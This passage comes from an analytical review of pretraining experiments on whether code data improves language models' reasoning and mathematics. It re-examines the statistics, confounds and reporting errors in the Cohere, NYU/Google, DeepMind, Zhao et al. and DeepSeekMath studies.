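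Two training runs with the same data and settings will produce slightly different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the documents are random. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), which covers several of the same tests, describes the usual standard for concluding that one dataset is better than another, which is a gain larger than the variation between random seeds. Aryabumi and colleagues report one result per recipe, without repeated seeds or error bars.

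Other projects suggest the likely variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports benchmark averages of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for a 3-billion-parameter model trained from three seeds. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports averages between 55.5 and 55.7 when only the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter run was repeated on three different sets of data. The second range is narrower partly because the three versions shared the first 90 percent of their training.

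By that yardstick, the 4.0-point difference before cooldown is too large to be ordinary seed noise, though a run can go wrong in other ways. The 0.8-point difference after cooldown is much less certain. Cohere's models were smaller than those in either project and the tests were different, so the scores could well vary more. One of the eleven reasoning tests, CB, has only 56 questions in its public validation set, so five changed answers would move the overall average by 0.8 points. Code-then-text also fell by 1.2 points during cooldown while every other recipe improved, which is another reason not to interpret differences of about a point.

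The single average also doesn't show how scores changed on each test. Scores on commonsense benchmarks can move in opposite directions when the data mixture changes, as they did for Fan and colleagues, so a four-point gain in the average of eleven tests could come from a broad improvement, or from big gains on a few tests and losses on the rest.

The results for open-ended writing are weaker still. The abstract's "6.6% improvement in generative win-rates" is the difference between winning 53.3 percent of comparisons and losing 46.7 percent. With 200 prompts, two equally good models would often split at least that unevenly by chance. After cooldown, balanced-then-text won 37.7 percent of comparisons against text-only (about 75), lost 33.7 percent (about 67) and tied the rest.

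The paper also reports that a model with code in its cooldown beat one with no cooldown "by 52.3% win-rates". That figure is the share of prompts it won, and its margin was much smaller. A model with a code-free cooldown won 48.2 percent, about eight prompts fewer. The cooldown data may have helped both models on the test, because it included Dolly, the collection of instructions that the test prompts come from. The paper doesn't mention removing the overlap.

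### Where the prose and the table disagree

Several percentages in the results section do not match the scores in the paper's own table:

| Comparison | In the prose | From the table |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: balanced-only over text-only | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| Knowledge: balanced-then-text over code-then-text | 21% | 4.2% |
| Programming: balanced-only over balanced-then-text | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| Programming: balanced-only over code-then-text | 54.5% | 120% |

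The table is probably right in each case. On reasoning, the prose also reports that code-then-text scored 8.8 percent above text-only and 2.9 percent above balanced-only, which implies that balanced-only scored 5.7 percent above text-only. On knowledge, Aryabumi and colleagues write in the preprint that starting from code gave the same performance as text-only, which matches the table. The 21 percent may have been meant as the lead over balanced-only, which is 22 percent.

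The programming figures are percentage losses presented as gains, which understates the benefit of code. The rise from 4.8 to 9.0 is 87.5 percent, while 46.7 percent is the fall from 9.0 to 4.8. None of the four errors affects the headline numbers, which the table reproduces exactly, but they make it unwise to quote a percentage from the paper without recalculating it from the scores.

### The larger models

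All the recipes with code did better at 2.8 billion parameters than at the smaller size, with the same number of tokens. Reasoning scores rose 5 to 9 percent, while knowledge and programming scores nearly tripled. Finishing on text still helped. On the average of reasoning and knowledge, code-then-text and balanced-then-text beat balanced-only by 6.9 and 6.1 percent, compared with about 5 percent for each at the smaller size.

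Aryabumi and colleagues infer that the trade-off between language and programming grows with model size. Their numbers support this for language, but the programming loss did not grow. Balanced-then-text trailed balanced-only by 46.7 percent at the smaller size and 46.3 percent at the larger one, and for code-then-text the deficit shrank from 54.5 to 43.1 percent.

At 2.8 billion parameters, Cohere's researchers discuss only comparisons between recipes that contain code. These comparisons confirm that the order of the data matters in a bigger model, but they don't test whether that model would have reasoned worse without code. The cooldown runs the researchers describe were at 470 million parameters only.

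In the preprint, Aryabumi and colleagues wrote that their findings should hold for larger models and longer training, since they had held from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The published version omits that sentence. The effects of changing the training data sometimes reverse over a range that small. When Fan and colleagues replaced general web pages with ones filtered for educational content, accuracy on tests of whether one sentence follows from another rose by 5.0 points in a model with 240 million parameters but fell by 4.4 points in a model with one billion.

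## Varying the share of code step by step: experiments from NYU and Google

The Cohere study trained each recipe once, so chance could explain its smaller differences. Its recipes also shared a fixed budget, so more code always meant less text. At about the same time, Petty and colleagues at New York University and Google ran a study that avoided both problems. They trained five models from different random seeds for every data mixture, and besides the fixed-budget comparison they ran an additive one, in which they added code without removing text. The final version of their paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2025.

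Their models are small, at 374 million parameters. The English came from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and the code from the GitHub files in The Pile, a public training corpus. They shuffled code and English together, so the code share stayed constant throughout training, with no cooldown. In the fixed-budget comparison, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, with a code share m between 0 and 90 percent. In the additive comparison, m stopped at 50 percent because the total number of tokens, N_language / (1 − m), grows without limit as m approaches 1.

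At a code share of 20 percent, for example, the additive total is 132 / (1 − 0.2) = 165 billion tokens. Petty and colleagues compare the model trained on this mixture with a language-only baseline trained on 165 billion tokens of English.

For each test, Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores against the code share and reported its slope. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy would rise by 10 percentage points if the code share went from 0% to 100%. The experiment varied the share by only 90 percentage points under a fixed budget and 50 in the additive comparison, so the gains within those ranges are nine-tenths and half of the slope, respectively.

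### Familiar words in new combinations

The main tests measure compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John" without having heard it. Petty and colleagues suspected that code might teach this ability, because programs reuse a small set of names in different arrangements.

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a benchmark for it. A model learns to translate simple English sentences into logical formulas, from training sentences with deliberate gaps. In training, a phrase such as "on the plate" describes only the object of a sentence, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate." The test then includes "The cake on the table burned," where the phrase describes the subject. The correct output is the first of these two lines:

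```
COGS:     *cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)
COGS-vf:  burn(theme = *cake(nmod.on = *table))
```

The asterisk stands for "the," and "theme" marks the thing the event happens to. The numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. The second line expresses the same sentence in COGS-vf, a variable-free version that drops the numbers. *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (2021) introduced this version because the type of grammar used in the paper could not handle variables.

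Putting a whole phrase in a new position is a structural case. In the easier lexical cases, a known word takes a new role, such as "hedgehog" appearing only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Kim and Linzen's models, which had no pretraining, got 96 to 99 percent of ordinary test sentences right but only 16 to 35 percent of the new combinations. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) still describes large language models as unreliable when familiar parts combine in new ways.

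Petty and colleagues fine-tuned each of their pretrained models on these tasks for 10,000 steps and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. The clearest comparison is between two kinds of model that both trained on 264 billion tokens, one on equal parts English and code and the other on English alone. These are the accuracies, in percent, that the fitted lines give for them:

| Test | Half code | English only |
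|---|---|---|
| COGS, lexical cases | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| COGS-vf, lexical cases | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| COGS, structural cases | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| COGS-vf, structural cases | 24.5 | 14.6 |

On the lexical cases, accuracy rose slightly as code was added, but it rose about as much when the extra tokens were English, so the gain comes from longer training. On the structural cases of COGS-vf, the slope was 0.165 in the additive comparison, while the language-only baselines got slightly worse with more English. Under a fixed budget, the slope was 0.147. Accuracy on this test of English sentences rose from about 19 percent with no code to about 32 percent when code had replaced 90 percent of the English.

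The lines are only approximate. All three start from the same condition, 132 billion tokens of English, but their accuracies there are 16.2, 17.0 and 18.6 percent. An error of about two points would still leave most of the ten-point gap in the table.

The meaning of the gap is less certain, because the improvement could come from one kind of sentence. Petty and colleagues report only a single average for the structural cases. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts only 3 of the 21 kinds of generalisation in COGS as structural. One puts a phrase in a new position, and the other two use deeper nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced."

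The format of the answers matters too. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) traced many of the near-zero scores on COGS to incidental features of its formulas, such as requiring exact position numbers. The scores of about 1 percent in the table are therefore weak evidence on whether code helps. Wu and colleagues also object to COGS-vf because it leaves out part of the meaning. Its formula for "A zebra needs to walk" includes a zebra twice without showing that both are the same animal, and they call high scores on this version "partly illusory." Petty and colleagues gave all their models the same test, so the advantage of the models trained on code is real, but the skill behind it is narrower than understanding new sentences.

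### Better answers or tidier ones?

Code might have helped simply by teaching models to close every open bracket, as both programs and logical formulas require. Kim and Linzen had noticed that their models often produced malformed formulas, and a model trained on code might make fewer such mistakes.

To check, Petty and colleagues counted how many outputs had balanced brackets. Under a fixed budget, the proportion with balanced brackets on the structural cases of COGS-vf fell slightly as the code share rose (slope −0.033), while accuracy went up, so better bracket matching can't explain the gain. They conclude that code helped the models learn which word fills which role, for example that the cake is the thing that burned.

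The additive results fit this explanation less well. The proportion of balanced outputs rose a little with code (a slope of 0.049) and fell with extra English (−0.132). At 264 billion tokens, the fitted lines give about 66 percent balanced outputs for the half-code models and 59 percent for the English-only ones. That gap of 6 or 7 points is not much smaller than the 10-point gap in accuracy, so more balanced output could account for some of the advantage over the baseline. Petty and colleagues also acknowledge that balanced brackets are a crude measure, since a formula can close all its brackets and still be malformed.

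Research on artificial languages casts some doubt on the idea that formal structure teaches grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports that brief training on artificial bracket languages before the main pretraining improves models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, it attributes the gains to better retrieval of earlier text and finds no consistent link to grammar.

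### Arithmetic

Petty and colleagues also tested the models, without fine-tuning, on BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out those about programming. Arithmetic improved most clearly. In the additive comparison, the slope rose steadily from 0.172 for one-digit problems to 0.397 for five-digit ones. On the five-digit problems, the fitted line rises from 19 percent correct with no code to 39 percent with 50 percent code.

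Under a fixed budget the gains were smaller, with slopes between 0.062 and 0.135. Accuracy peaked at a code share of 40 to 50 percent and then tended to fall, most noticeably on problems with more digits. The models may have seen too little English, but the additive comparison can't confirm that explanation because it stops at 50 percent, about where the fixed-budget decline begins. The peak is well above the 25 percent that did best on Cohere's average of reasoning and knowledge, so the best code share depends on the test.

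The models may not have been doing much arithmetic. The questions are multiple-choice, and one is 68824 times 42716, with the options 9033448237, 3839424324, 18962582, 564059290599, banana, house and 2939885984. A model that rules out the two words has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly, and one that also rules out the two numbers of the wrong length has a one-in-three chance. If other questions are similar, a model could go from 19 to 39 percent largely by learning what a plausible answer looks like.

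The paper gives no slopes for language-only baselines on arithmetic, so some of the additive gain could come from longer training. Longer training can't explain the fixed-budget gain.

### What got worse

English passivisation tests compositional generalisation with English input and output. A model turns "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" into "her walrus above some zebra was admired by our vultures," and the test sentences again use combinations missing from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy fell steeply as the share of code rose, though it should have risen if code taught a general skill of recombining parts. Under a fixed budget the slope was −0.416, which corresponds to a drop from 89 percent accuracy with no code to 52 percent at a code share of 90 percent.

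Accuracy also fell when the models kept all their English. At 264 billion tokens, the fitted lines give 64 percent for the half-code models and 82 percent for the English-only ones. The English-only models also got worse, from 91 to 82 percent as their training data doubled, so code is not responsible for the whole decline. The line for the models with code starts at 78 percent and the English-only line at 91, although both starting points represent models trained without code. Either the first small amount of code causes much of the drop, or the scores vary too much for a straight line to describe them.

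Later papers sometimes omit the distinction between formal and English outputs. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) cites Petty and colleagues and the Cohere study for the claim that code improves language models' "abilities for compositional generalization." Petty and colleagues' results support this for logical formulas but suggest the opposite for English sentences.

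Petty and colleagues single out four BigBench tasks that declined as well. One asks which meaning a group of words shares (pyre, antipyretic and pyrotechnics all have to do with fire). Another asks for general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has. The third poses puzzles about imaginary situations, and the fourth asks whether an indirect reply means yes or no. The fitted lines give these scores, in percent:

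| Task | Fixed budget: 0% → 90% code | Additive: 0% → 50% code |
|---|---|---|
| Common morphemes | 36.4 → 28.0 | 34.9 → 32.5 |
| General knowledge | 24.6 → 17.0 | 24.0 → 19.2 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 55.2 → 51.0 | 56.4 → 53.3 |
| Implicatures (indirect replies) | 52.0 → 50.8 | 51.2 → 51.5 |

The paper's text describes performance on all four tasks as declining in both comparisons, but its table of slopes shows a very slight rise on implicatures in the additive comparison. Guessing would score 50 on that task, and the models scored barely above that with or without code, so the implicatures results are no evidence that code does harm.

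The loss on general knowledge is more informative. In the additive comparison, these models trained on all 132 billion tokens of English and still lost about five points, so a lack of English text can't explain the loss. Petty and colleagues suggest that the proportion of English matters as well as the amount, because a model that trains on relatively less English may form weaker expectations about how language works. Another possibility is that a model with 374 million parameters has limited capacity, and what it learns about code crowds out facts. If so, larger models should lose less, but this experiment can't test that.

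These four tasks are also a biased selection, because Petty and colleagues found them by searching for tasks whose scores fell. With so many tasks, some scores will fall by chance whatever the training data.

### All the tasks together

To find out whether the pattern as a whole could be chance, Petty and colleagues used a permutation test, which compares the real results with scrambled versions of them:

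1. For each BigBench task, fit a line to the scores and record its slope. A positive slope means that models with more code did better.
2. Shuffle the code shares within each task, so that a score from a model with no code might now carry the label "60 percent," and fit the lines again. These slopes show how much variation to expect if code made no difference.
3. Compare the real slopes with the shuffled ones. Is their average higher? Are they more spread out? Are the best ones better?
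4. Put the real and shuffled slopes in one pool, deal them at random into two groups, and measure the same differences. Repeat this 10,000 times.

The p-value is the proportion of random deals that give a difference at least as large as the real one. A small value means that chance would rarely produce such a result. For multiple-choice tasks under a fixed budget, the p-values were:

| Difference between real and shuffled slopes | p-value |
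|---|---|
| Variance (how spread out they are) | 0.0002 |
| Upper quartile (the slope that the best quarter of tasks exceed) | 0.006 |
| Mean | 0.10 |
| Lower quartile (the slope that the worst quarter fall below) | 0.74 |

Code's effect on some tasks was larger than chance would explain, as were the gains on the tasks that benefited most. The average task did not improve significantly, and the worst quarter of tasks did not decline significantly, though performance on a few tasks could still have dropped sharply.

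In their discussion, Petty and colleagues conclude that code brings a statistically significant overall improvement on BigBench. The mean would be the natural measure of that, but its p-value of 0.10 is above their threshold of 0.05. The upper quartile can rise without the average improving. The paper's abstract and introduction are more careful, describing gains on some kinds of task and losses on others.

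The p-values in the table also cover only one of four conditions. Petty and colleagues ran the same test on the additive comparison and on tasks where the model writes its own answer, and they report generally similar results. In the additive comparison, though, the slopes for written answers were no more spread out than the shuffled ones. They tested six measures in each condition, including two not in the table above. The usual strict correction for all 24 tests requires each p-value to be below about 0.002. Of the two significant results in the table, only the variance meets this threshold.

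Petty and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should train on more code than popular corpora such as The Pile contain. They add that they did not study how instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would change the results, and that their analysis counts every task equally. Equal weighting is a serious limitation for a chatbot, because these models got worse at general knowledge and fluent English, which its users need far more often than logical formulas.

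### Nine mixtures at Google DeepMind

In a February 2026 study, Fan and colleagues built nine mixtures by pairing each of three sources of web pages with code shares of 25, 35 and 45 percent. Their models had 240 million or one billion parameters.

In the larger models, scores on HellaSwag and PIQA fell as the code share rose, while those on SIQA tended to rise. The size of the HellaSwag correlation is uncertain because the paper's text gives −0.94 for the larger models, but a figure caption gives −0.80 for the larger models and −0.94 for the smaller ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that code may help with more abstract kinds of reasoning.

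No statistical adjustment can isolate the effect of code here, because every step that added 10 percentage points of code also added 10 points of reference material and removed 20 points of web pages. A correlation of −0.94 with code is therefore also a correlation of −0.94 with reference material and +0.94 with web pages. The apparent benefit of code for science has the same problem. After fine-tuning, the larger models' science scores correlated at +0.73 with code share, but the mixtures with the most code also had three times as much reference material, which included scientific papers.

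All nine mixtures contain at least 25 percent code, so the study has no code-free baseline. Its results are compatible with Cohere's, since scores could rise between 0 and 25 percent code and fall after that.

With only nine data points, the SIQA correlation of +0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.9. SIQA is also an especially noisy test for models of this size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, with three random seeds each, and found it hard at every scale to predict which corpus would do better on SIQA. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds could be up to 2 points on most tests for some corpora. Fan and colleagues mention no repeated runs. The length of their training is also unclear, because the text gives 52 billion tokens for the larger models, while the listed batch size and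 number of steps come to about 210 billion.

Some correlations changed sign with model size. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation with code share was +0.12 at 240 million parameters and −0.68 at one billion. Fan and colleagues take this as a warning against choosing data based on small experiments. The warning is sensible, but this example supports it only weakly, because a standard test for the difference between two correlations, each based on nine points, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

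Magnusson and colleagues measured the risk more directly. They ranked their 25 corpora by the average score of models with 150 million parameters, then checked the ranking against models with one billion. The small models picked the better of two corpora about 80 percent of the time, which makes them a useful but imperfect guide. Petty and colleagues' models, with 374 million parameters, fall between these two sizes. Magnusson and colleagues also released models trained on the Dolma corpus with its code removed, at 14 sizes up to one billion parameters, so other researchers can check, without training new models, how the effect of code changes with scale.

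## Training without standalone programs: an experiment on a 10-trillion-token corpus

In the experiments described so far, the code came with English comments and, in some runs, documentation and discussion threads, so any benefit could have come from the English. In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Zhao and colleagues tried to test the programs alone. They pretrained models from scratch with and without standalone programs, and kept documents that mix code with explanation in both versions. The models trained with the programs were much better at programming and, on average, worse at mathematics. Zhao and colleagues conclude that standalone code "does not act as a general reasoning enhancer", and that structured documents mixing code or mathematics with explanation better account for the gains other researchers found.

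### Seven domains and a model with experts

The corpus has seven parts: web pages, code, Code-NL, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. The code part consists of files, mainly from GitHub, that are more than 60 percent code. The researchers removed comments from these files and discarded any that would not parse. Code-NL comes mostly from web pages and mixed formats such as notebooks. Much of it applies code to problems in mathematics, finance or science, describing the problem before the program and explaining the answer after it.

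Most of the models are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller networks instead, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and passes the token only to those with the highest scores. This lets developers add parameters without a matching increase in computation. In Zhao and colleagues' version, a layer's output for a token x is

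output = E_s(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the selected experts, gᵢ is the router's weight for expert i, and E_s is a shared expert that processes every token. The main model has 64 experts. For comparison, the researchers also trained versions with 32 and 16 experts and two dense models with one billion and five billion parameters.

It is probably the corpus that contains 10 trillion tokens, with each model trained on a small part of it. The settings listed for a 16-expert model are 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each, with no sequence length given. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, a common choice, that is about 200 billion tokens. Reaching 10 trillion would take sequences of more than 200,000 tokens.

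The listed learning rate is constant after a short warm-up, so there was apparently no cooldown. In the Cohere study, cooldown closed most of the reasoning gap between the text-only model and the best recipe with code, so it might have changed these results as well.

### Mathematics with and without the programs

This was a fixed-budget comparison. When Zhao and colleagues removed the code, they enlarged the other six domains in proportion to fill the space. For the 64-expert model, they report how much including standalone code changed each score, relative to the model without it:

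| Test | Relative change with standalone code |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | −14.38% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.53% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% |
| MATH | −22.64% |
| CollegeMath | −12.48% |
| MathBench | −10.23% |
| CMath (Chinese school problems) | −3% |
| GSM8K | +0.4% |
| HellaSwag | −2.39% |
| PIQA | −2.11% |

Code appears to make no difference on easy word problems and to greatly harm performance on hard ones, but these are relative changes, and the paper does not state the main model's actual scores. Its appendix gives scores for the four smaller models. Each cell below shows the percentage correct with standalone code, then the percentage without it.

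| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva-Math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.40 / 33.60 | 10.22 / 9.33 | 9.93 / 13.60 | 54.59 / 56.48 |
| 16 experts | 24.00 / 27.00 | 14.22 / 10.81 | 9.93 / 13.24 | 46.40 / 49.73 |
| Dense, 5 billion | 38.00 / 45.40 | 15.56 / 12.91 | 18.01 / 14.34 | 64.59 / 63.08 |
| Dense, 1 billion | 22.80 / 25.60 | 4.15 / 0.59 | 7.35 / 6.99 | 26.99 / 29.57 |

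The loss on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, is well supported. All four models did worse with code, and two of the gaps exceed seven points, which chance would seldom produce on a test of that length. On OlympiadBench, all four models did better with code, although the main text reports a loss of nearly half for the 64-expert model. On Minerva-Math, the two mixture-of-experts models did worse with code, while the two dense models did slightly or clearly better. The scores on that test are all multiples of 1/272, so it probably has 272 questions, and a gap of 3.7 points amounts to ten questions. The two largest losses reported for the 64-expert model therefore deserve the least weight.

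Zhao and colleagues describe the appendix results as consistent with the main ones. The average across mathematics tests does show an effect in the same direction, but a smaller one. On the tests that the appendix lists, the models with code average 0.9 to 2.1 points lower, a relative loss of 3 to 6 percent.

The main text also reports that including mathematics in the corpus lowered the 64-expert model's score on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about what code does, by 17.30 percent. But in the appendix, all four models scored higher on it when they had trained on mathematics. The appendix also has errors. The 32- and 16-expert models have identical averages in four of the five groups of tests, even though their scores on the individual tests differ. The paper reports no runs repeated with different random seeds, so a large change on one test in one model is weak evidence.

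The losses on everyday knowledge are modest but more consistent. The 16-expert model and both dense models scored 1.2 to 1.7 points lower on HellaSwag when trained with code, which agrees with the decline that Fan and colleagues saw as the code share rose. The one-billion-parameter model lost 5.7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 13.4 points on ARC-Easy. The five-billion-parameter model lost 1.8 and 3.9 points, respectively. One possible reading of the losses that Petty and colleagues found is that code crowds facts out of small models. If so, larger models should lose less. The larger model did lose less here, but this is only one pair of models.

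When trained without standalone code, the five-billion-parameter model still solved 25 percent of HumanEval, compared with 48.8 percent when trained with it. Cohere's text-only model, though much smaller, could solve almost no programming problems. Zhao and colleagues' "code-free" models had evidently learned a good deal of programming, presumably from Code-NL and web pages. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding standalone programs to training data that already contains some code. Training on some code might help with reasoning even if adding more does not.

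### How much of the loss is missing mathematics?

Removing code changes more than the amount of code. If code has share c of the mixture and another domain has share p, then after the removal that domain's share is

p / (1 − c)

Suppose the mixture is 20 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. Removing the code raises mathematics to 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5 percent, so the model trained without code gets a quarter more mathematics. It also gets a quarter more Code-NL, some of which contains worked mathematical problems. The paper does not give the real proportions, but it states that code typically makes up 10 to 30 percent of the data for general-purpose models. Removing that much code would increase the other domains by 11 to 43 percent.

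A third set of models, trained on no mathematics, allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. These models scored between 3.0 and 11.6 percent on MATH500. The models trained on the full corpus scored 20.2 points higher on average, so the whole mathematics domain was worth roughly that much. If a quarter more mathematics added a quarter of that gain, scores would rise by 5.1 points, which is also the margin by which the models without code outscored those with it. On these assumptions, extra mathematics could explain the entire advantage, and the programs themselves would not have lowered scores.

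The close match is partly luck. The 20 percent code share is a guess, and at 10 percent the estimate falls to 2.2 points. More data also tends to bring diminishing returns, so adding 25 percent more mathematics probably increases the benefit by less than 25 percent. On GSM8K, the same calculation predicts a gain of 5.6 points from removing code, but the actual average gain was 1.6. Either returns had already diminished on GSM8K, or standalone programs were helping with easy problems and removing them cancelled part of the benefit from the extra mathematics.

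Zhao and colleagues say their design measures "fixed-budget substitution effects", and an appendix attributes the decline in mathematics to the smaller budget left for mathematical data. That decline matters to a developer who has to fit everything into a set amount of computation, but the developer can avoid it by cutting web pages instead of mathematics to make room for code. Testing whether programs themselves interfere with learning mathematics would require holding the number of mathematics tokens constant while adding code, as in Petty and colleagues' additive comparison.

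There is less evidence for the paper's other claim, that the benefits seen in earlier studies came from code-text data. Every model's training data included Code-NL, so the experiment did not measure its contribution. The claim also does not fit the Cohere study well, because most of the code in that study's mixtures was ordinary source files. However, those files may have kept their comments, and Cohere's text corpus had no GitHub or StackExchange documents, so its baseline was closer to having no code.

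*MathCoder2* (2024) offers some indirect support for code-text data. It reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter code model scored 17.8 percent on MATH after further training on a corpus of mathematical text and code, including code that another model had written to express the mathematics. The same model scored 9.4 percent when the further training used OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The two corpora differ in other ways too, so the added code may account for only part of the improvement.

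### Mathematics that looks like code

Zhao and colleagues then looked for documents within the mathematics domain that might teach reasoning better than the rest. They call these documents "cognitive scaffolds", and they found them with a classifier that had never seen any mathematics:

1. They collected 200,000 samples of code as positive examples and 200,000 samples of ordinary web text as negative ones. They removed text with indentation, grouped brackets or programming keywords from the negative set.
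2. They trained FastText, a simple and fast text classifier, to tell the two apart.
3. They ran it over the mathematics domain and kept every document that scored above a threshold, meaning that it resembled code more than prose.
4. They put these documents in place of other mathematics, so that the total amount of mathematics stayed the same.

The paper illustrates the result with the problem of finding all integers n such that n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. In the solution, d stands for n² + n + 1. Since n³ leaves remainder 1 when divided by d, n⁵ can be replaced by n². The second expression becomes 2n² + 1, and subtracting 2d leaves −2n − 1. So d must divide 2n + 1, which is possible only for a few small values of n. Each step of the solution has its own heading and indented lines, much like a function in a program.

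With the scaffolds, average mathematics scores rose by 17.56 percent in relative terms. OlympiadBench rose by 47.78 percent, CollegeMath by 30.05 and MATH by 23.17, while programming scores fell by only about 1 percent. Scores on the easier mathematics tests also fell, by 6.29 percent on GSM8K and 2.00 percent on CMath. Zhao and colleagues suggest that formal structure hinders a model on problems it could solve directly in plain language. The scaffolds also replaced other mathematics, which could explain the drop if the replaced material included many short word problems like those in GSM8K.

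This comparison is better controlled than the removal of code, because the amount of mathematics did not change. It is less clear what the classifier selected for. On held-out examples, 99.98 percent of the samples it labelled as code were code, but that says little about whether it can recognise good mathematical reasoning. Zhao and colleagues compared the selected documents with the original MATH corpus:

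| Feature | MATH corpus | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text that is symbols | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Average number of derivation steps | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Indentation ratio | 0.0006 | 0.5446 |
| Text length | 531 | 2,821 |

The scaffolds are over five times as long but contain only about 30 percent more steps. The largest difference by far is in indentation, as one would expect from a classifier trained to separate code from unindented prose. The gains might come from explicit reasoning, as Zhao and colleagues believe, or from longer and more complete solutions. They might also come from the sources that tend to format mathematics this way, since the domain includes synthetic material the researchers generated themselves. Replacing the same amount of mathematics with unindented solutions of similar length would have helped separate these explanations.

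Zhao and colleagues tried only one replacement ratio and do not claim that more is always better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, varied the ratio in a related experiment. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of mathematics, replacing general mathematical web text with worked reasoning examples in steps of 10 percent. They measured how well the model predicted the text of GSM8K solutions, with lower numbers being better:

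| Share of reasoning examples | Prediction error on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

The best share was about 20 percent, and beyond 50 percent the examples did more harm than good. Much of the harm at high shares probably came from repetition, because the pool of examples held only 277 million tokens and the last model went through it about 36 times. The best share would probably be higher with a larger pool, since Huang and colleagues found that it rose as they made more of the pool available. Their examples also improved predictions on GSM8K, while Zhao and colleagues' scaffolds lowered accuracy on the same test, so "structured reasoning data" evidently covers material with quite different effects.

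### Following tokens to the experts

Because the main models are mixtures of experts, Zhao and colleagues could record which experts the router sent each token to. They gave mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions to models trained on different data and compared how the tokens were distributed across the experts. They measured the differences with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more.

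Removing standalone code from training changed the routing markedly on programming questions and somewhat on mathematics questions. Removing the scaffolds produced smaller changes, spread across the three subjects. Zhao and colleagues infer that code helps maintain a distinct pattern of expert use for programming, and that scaffolds improve reasoning without disrupting the routing. They even suggest that scaffolds act as "cross-domain stabilizing signals".

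The same observations could also be explained more simply. Swapping some mathematics for other mathematics changes the data less than deleting a whole domain, so it would be expected to change routing less. The paper also gives no baseline for how much routing differs between two models trained on the same data from different random seeds, which makes it hard to tell whether a given divergence is large. In addition, experts with the same number may serve different functions in separately trained models.

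Measuring routing while models write their own answers also mixes differences in the text with differences in the router. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) examined which experts in three mixture-of-experts models were activated by 60 models' solutions to 30 competition problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, about the same overlap as between one model's solutions to different problems. A model trained without standalone code will write different programs from one trained with it, which could shift the routing even if the two models had identical routers.

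Routing is also a coarse guide to what a model is doing. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that a typical expert responds to many unrelated topics, so a change in its use is hard to interpret as a change in one subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines individual neurons within experts and finds that their relative importance kept shifting during pretraining, while the ranking of whole experts looked comparatively stable. Scaffolds could therefore have changed the model's computation a great deal without much effect on routing. The routing results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' account of how code and mathematics interact, but add little support for it.

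### DeepSeekMath: code first, then mathematics

Two years earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on code improves reasoning, "at least for mathematical reasoning". The researchers took a general language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored about 3 percent on both GSM8K and MATH, and continued its pretraining in four ways. BBH in the table is a set of 23 difficult tasks, most of which need several steps of reasoning.

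| Further training (billions of tokens) | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K using Python | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 general text, then 150 mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 32.7 |
| 400 code, then 150 mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 35.3 |
| 150 mathematics only | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 32.5 |
| 400 code and 150 mathematics, mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 35.6 |

The positive conclusion comes from the first two rows. Both models finished with the same amount of mathematics, and the one that had trained on code beforehand scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K and 0.9 points higher on MATH. The last two rows complicate this conclusion because mixing code into the mathematics lowered the scores by 2.9 and 1.0 points, except when the model could write Python to get its answer. All four differences are small enough that they could well be due to chance, and Shao and colleagues report only one run of each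 kind.

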